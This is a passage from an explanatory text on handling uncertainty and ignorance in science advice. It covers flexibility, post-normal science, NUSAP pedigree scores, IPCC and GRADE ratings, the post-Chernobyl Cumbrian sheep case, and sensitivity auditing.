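The case for flexibility does not require a complete list of futures. In 1980 David Collingridge argued that people who develop a technology without knowing its side effects should keep their decisions correctable, monitor the effects widely, and stay flexible. A town that can change course may be able to respond to saltwater in its wells even if nobody foresaw it.

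How much this helps depends on how soon people notice the problem. In the example of the three policies, suppose that A is a structure that costs the same whenever the government builds it, and that C is a programme paid for in ten equal yearly instalments. In the fourth future, C costs 2.5 a year. If the government notices after two years and builds A instead, it pays 5 + 11 = 16. Its regret is 5, less than A's largest regret of 6, so C is again the better choice. If it notices after four years, it pays 10 + 11 = 21, and its regret is 10. By this rule, C is the better choice only if the government notices within about 2.4 years.

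People can miss the deadline for changing a policy even when they have the data. Readings of the ozone hole sat unprocessed for months, and the satellite team then spent more time checking its instrument. A government also has to persuade voters and contractors to abandon a failed programme, which can take longer than noticing the failure.

Some decisions are hard to reverse. Nobody can round up a moth species once it has been released to eat cactus, and the owners of the Channel Tunnel could change their fares but could not recover the money they had spent digging it. A government that is unsure whether its list of futures is complete therefore has a reason to prefer a reversible policy, even if that policy costs somewhat more in every future on the list. It cannot work out from the list how much more is worth paying, because that depends on how likely and how harmful the unlisted futures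 are.

Flexibility also helps little when the first sign of something the model left out is a disaster. A plan to move the pumps after the first flood would not have saved the simple nuclear plant, because that flood destroys the core. The plant needs protection that is already in place, such as defence in depth.

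## Post-normal science: judging quality and widening who is asked

Outsiders can add to a list of uncertainties, as they might have done in the Metropolitan Water District study, and they can also question the numbers already in a model. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz built both ideas into a general account of how science should advise governments. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) is about problems such as pollution and sea-level rise, where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The historian Thomas Kuhn had used "normal science" for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions, when researchers take their methods for granted and rarely discuss values. Funtowicz and Ravetz chose "post-normal" because they thought that routine no longer suited problems like sea-level rise.

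### Uncertainty against stakes

They explain the idea with a diagram. Systems uncertainty increases along the bottom, and decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and values that depend on the decision, increase up the side. Two curves divide the space into three zones around the corner where both are low. The examples below are for the town deciding about its sea wall.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Example |
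|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical: the numbers are inexact, and standard statistics can deal with that | Small, with a simple purpose | Measuring the sea level with a tide gauge |
| Professional consultancy | Methodological: theories or data may be unreliable, so someone has to use judgement | A client's purposes, which may be complex | Designing a wall for the town |
| Post-normal science | Epistemological: the uncertainty cannot be removed and borders on ignorance | Conflicting purposes | Deciding which districts to give up to the sea |

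Funtowicz and Ravetz illustrate epistemological uncertainty with computer modellers recognising "completeness uncertainties", which can undermine a whole study. A problem is post-normal if either its uncertainty or its stakes are high, so even a well-understood problem can be post-normal if people want incompatible things. A problem can also move from one zone to another, as lead in petrol did when people agreed, before the evidence was conclusive, that the health hazard was unacceptable.

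People can place a problem on the diagram only according to the uncertainty they have noticed, which is a weakness when something has been left out. Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, recalls that risk assessors approved CFCs in the 1960s without knowing that the gases would reach the stratosphere. At the time, CFCs would have seemed to belong in the applied science zone.

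### A number and its pedigree

Funtowicz and Ravetz also devised NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), a notation for reporting how good a number is. The first three parts are familiar from any measurement with an error bar. The assessment is a brief judgement, such as "optimistic" or, in statistics, a significance level. The pedigree describes how the number was produced, which experts score from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria.

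Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, applied the notation to the solvents that evaporate from paint in the Netherlands. The estimate for 1998 was 52,000 tonnes, and 95 per cent of the simulated totals fell within 15 per cent of it. The inputs included the amount of imported paint, which came from trade statistics, and the share of solvent in that paint, which was assumed.

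| Criterion | Amount of imported paint | Solvent share of imported paint |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how close is the thing measured to the thing wanted? | 3 (good fit) | 1 (weak correlation) |
| Empirical basis: how direct are the observations? | 4 (large sample, measured directly) | 2 (modelled or derived data) |
| Method: how sound is the procedure by the field's own standards? | 4 (best available practice) | 1.5 (between "preliminary" and "acceptable") |
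| Validation: has anyone checked it against independent data? | 2 (checked, but not independently) | 0 (no check) |
| Strength: total divided by 16 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Nobody had checked the assumed solvent share against anything. It was one of six inputs, out of the twelve that the experts scored, with a strength of about 0.3 or less. The other five were guesses about how much thinner painters add. To get the 15 per cent spread, analysts asked experts for a range for each input and combined the ranges by computer, as in a PRA. The spread therefore looks reasonably narrow even though much of the total depends on guesswork.

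Van der Sluijs and colleagues then plotted each input's strength against its contribution to the spread of the total. The inputs that most need attention are both weak and influential, and the solvent share was the worst of them. A weak input that seems to have little influence can also be a problem, because the theory behind it may be so poor that a better version of the model would give it more influence.

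The scores are judgements, and averaging them can hide a serious gap. An input that scores 4 on three criteria and 0 on validation still has a strength of 0.75. A model with a good pedigree can also leave something out. The 1993 energy model at LEP omitted the effect of the railway, yet it would have scored close to the maximum, because physicists based it on direct measurements and checked it against calibrations several times a week.

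### Confidence and likelihood

Other fields also rate evidence separately from probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors two scales. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. The confidence scale has five steps, from very low to very high. Authors choose a step based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

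Medical guideline panels often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence on a single scale of high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating for a risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that researchers left unfavourable studies unpublished. It can raise the rating for reasons such as a very large effect.

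Imprecision is only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating, so evidence with a narrow interval can still be rated poorly. Suppose a study of half a million people finds that coffee drinkers are 10 to 14 per cent less likely to die in a given year. The interval is narrow, but the evidence starts with a rating of "low" because people who choose to drink coffee may differ from others in ways that nobody recorded.

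*Don't know, can't know* examines criticisms of the IPCC's attempt to separate likelihood from confidence. One difficulty is clear from Ord and colleagues' formula, in which a report's figure is the probability of an event if the argument is sound. If "very likely" already allows for weak evidence, a low confidence rating counts the same doubt twice. Otherwise, readers have to lower the 90 per cent themselves, without guidance on how far. IPCC authors mostly avoid the problem by giving likelihoods only for findings in which they have high confidence. Pedigree scores have the same limitation, since no rule converts a strength of 0.28 into a wider interval.

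### Wynne's and Stirling's categories

Brian Wynne described four states of knowledge in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) and restated them in his 2019 slides. Under *risk*, people know the possible effects and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, they may know the effects but not the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they don't know some of the important effects, so they can't ask the right questions. *Indeterminacy* arises because knowledge holds only under certain conditions. People forget those conditions and apply the knowledge where it may not hold, or assume more control over a complex system than anyone has.

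Andy Stirling arranges similar categories by which part of a risk calculation is in doubt, the set of possibilities or the probability of each one.

| | Possibilities are clear | Possibilities are in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities are known** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities are not known** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling uses "uncertainty" in Knight's sense, and his "ignorance" is close to ontological uncertainty. His "ambiguity" covers disagreement about which outcomes count as harm, whether an outcome is fair, and which alternatives to compare. People can disagree about these even when they have all the relevant data, so ambiguity is another reason a list of outcomes may leave out something that matters to somebody.

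In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling objects to treating all four as risk. He says nuclear models put a large release of radioactivity at less than once in a million years for a given reactor, but the actual rate has been more than once in 4,000 years. Like Raju, he counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima separately. Counting them as one would halve the rate, but it would still be more than a hundred times what the models suggested.

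Wynne's slides include an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a government biotechnology commission asked the chair of the committee advising on the release of genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which ones. The commissioner said nobody could specify them in advance, and suggested warning ministers that they might exist. The chair refused, saying scientists could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

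The chair was right that a committee cannot assess a hazard that nobody has described, but the commissioner had asked for a warning, which can be given without describing the hazard. Wynne thinks people can also judge where ignorance is likely to be greater, for example where companies hurry to sell products based on immature science. Benjamin and colleagues likewise took time pressure and new technology into account when setting margins for rockets.

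### The sheep in Cumbria

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and some other areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne uses interviews with the farmers to describe what happened next.

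The forecast relied on measurements from alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up again, and the lambs were therefore expected to be contaminated only once, by fallout on the grass. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from soil to grass to sheep and back to the soil. Researchers had studied erosion in upland soils and how deep substances sink into them, but not the chemistry of caesium there. In Wynne's terms this was indeterminacy, because the scientists had forgotten the conditions under which their knowledge held. A GRADE panel would call the clay-soil measurements indirect evidence for the hills.

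After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely, though for a smaller area. Griffiths (2012), then a Welsh minister, put the number of British farms originally restricted at 9,800, with more than 4 million sheep. In March 2012, 327 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria were still under some restriction. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. Scientists had first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but they lasted almost 26 years.

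The farmers knew other things that the scientists had left out. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the valleys had so little grass that one farmer said they would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but a farmer pointed out that sheep do not eat straw. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would lock up the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in pens, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

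The farmers also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test. The inspector tested them again, and only three failed.

Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The scientists ruled this out by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so older material contains a higher proportion of caesium-137. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. The scientists later accepted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

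If half the caesium-137 in a sample has a ratio of two to one and half has a ratio of ten to one, the mixture has a ratio of 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3 to one. The test could therefore have measured each source's share, but the scientists had presented it as a way to choose between Chernobyl and Sellafield. The farmers were right to question that either-or choice, although some of their reasons were poor. Some thought steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had contaminated the hills, and others believed the authorities had known about the problem for years and were waiting for an accident to blame.

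### Asking more people

Funtowicz and Ravetz would have included the farmers in an "extended peer community". In ordinary science, specialists check one another's work. For post-normal problems, Funtowicz and Ravetz want everyone with a stake in the issue to help check the evidence. These people may know which data fit local conditions, and they have "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official documents. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of Lyme disease, where residents noticed a pattern in a set of vague symptoms before doctors recognised it as a disease spread by ticks.

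The earlier search example supports widening who is asked. There, a search that found nothing lowered the probability of a missing cause from one half to about 17 per cent. If a second group has a 50 per cent chance of finding a cause the first group missed, and also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. If the second group has the same blind spots as the first, the probability stays at about 17 per cent. Hill farmers are more likely than a second team of physicists to have different blind spots from the first team.

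But the farmers would not have corrected the three-week forecast, because they did not know how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last much longer and had told the government, but that the physicists' outlook dominated its advice. Wynne calls who knew what extremely complex. If the ecologists were right, advisers would have needed to consult more kinds of scientist to catch the main error, and farmers to catch the mistakes about grazing and fences.

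Both kinds of check can happen before a crisis. In evidence to Parliament in 1988, a Cumbrian environmental group noted that the emergency limits published by the national radiation board a month before Chernobyl had overlooked sheep meat. Cumbrian sheep farmers could have told the board that people there ate and sold it.

### Auditing a model's assumptions and purpose

An extended peer community needs some way to question a mathematical model. In 2013 Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and several colleagues, including Funtowicz and van der Sluijs, proposed one called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to find out which affect the result. Sensitivity auditing also examines the assumptions behind the model, who built it and for what purpose.

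A simplified version of the sheep forecast, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose a lamb has four times the permitted level of caesium, and the level halves every ten days once the grass is clean. The lamb is fit for sale after 20 days. If a sensitivity analysis varies the halving time from 8 to 12 days, the wait is between 16 and 24 days, and the forecast of about three weeks seems reliable. But if the grass stays contaminated and the caesium in it halves only every ten years, the wait is 20 years. No plausible halving time for the lamb would have produced that answer, because the mistake was assuming the grass would be clean.

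Saltelli and his colleagues give seven rules. In paraphrase, an auditor should:

- check whether people are using the mathematics to impress or persuade;
- hunt for assumptions, including unstated ones;
- check whether the modellers have understated uncertainty in the inputs to make the output look precise;
- look for sensitive assumptions before critics find them;
- make the model open to inspection;
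- check that it answers the right question;
- vary all the uncertain assumptions together instead of one at a time.

In the sheep case, a search for assumptions could have started by asking what kind of soil the data came from. Asking about the forecast's purpose also matters, because the government was using it to reassure farmers, and a confident "three weeks" served that purpose better than a range would have.

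An auditor can still miss an assumption that nobody recognises as one. Van der Sluijs and colleagues mapped every step of the calculations in two Dutch environmental studies and found 23 assumptions behind one indicator and 24 behind the other. These lists covered what the analysts had done. Finding a cause that was left out of the calculations requires someone who knows about it.

### Objections and replies

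Critics have long complained that the boundaries of post-normal science are vague. Commenting on a short online guide by Funtowicz, David Wojick, who analyses policy debates, wrote that the scope of post-normal science was unclear and that the name sounds like a claim to replace normal science. Funtowicz replied that it is not meant to become a new normal. He described it as a development of "trans-science", a term the physicist Alvin Weinberg used in 1972 for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

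This answers the complaint about the name but not the one about scope. The diagram's axes have no units, and high stakes alone are enough, so most public disputes could qualify. In 2014 Peter Gluckman, then chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, applied the idea to problems as varied as obesity, offshore oil, family violence and early-childhood education. The vagueness does little harm if the diagram only reminds advisers to consult more widely. It matters more if an official uses it to decide which studies need an extended review, because an official who finds the review inconvenient can place the problem in another zone.

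A more serious worry is that people will use uncertainty to delay decisions they dislike. Wojick expects them to fight over NUSAP scores like everything else, with supporters of a policy rating the evidence strong and opponents rating it weak. Funtowicz and Ravetz saw part of this problem in 1993, when they described campaigners who treat scientists as "hired guns" and ignore evidence against their own side. They asked whether such people belong in an extended peer community, and answered that science has always had such members, but a shared commitment to integrity has kept its quality up. They left open how a much wider community would maintain that commitment.

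Stirling replies that a closed process can be manipulated too, because interested parties can choose the assumptions that give the number they want. Pedigree scoring also offers some protection if people apply it to every claim. An industry that says a chemical is harmless, or a campaigner who says it is deadly, would have to show how the effect was measured and who checked it. Scoring helps only if the people doing it are willing to mark down their own side's claims.

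There is little evidence that wider participation improves results. Supporters of participation mostly cite individual cases, such as Lyme disease and the Cumbrian sheep, and people are more likely to write about local knowledge when it turns out to be right. The farmers Wynne interviewed were right about fences and grass, partly right about Sellafield and probably wrong about the cooling towers. His interviews do not show how often a panel with farmers would have done better than one without.

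The recent debate has done little to fill this gap. In a 2025 plenary on public health, the ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, presented Funtowicz's view that real decisions call for knowledge that is fit for its purpose rather than absolute truth, and that this knowledge is reached through dialogue between experts and extended peer communities. *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science* (De Marchi and Funtowicz, 2026) uses a short case study in environmental health to illustrate how professionals and citizens can work together throughout a research project. Both sources explain why participation might be worthwhile, but a single case cannot show whether it usually improves the result.

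Defenders can say that participation has value even if it does not improve the science, because people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. That is a good argument, but Funtowicz and Ravetz did not rely on it. They wrote that extending the peer community was necessary for science to be effective. Researchers could test this by having two panels review the same model, one made up of specialists and the other including people who live with the problem, and later counting how many of the omissions each panel named turned out to be real.
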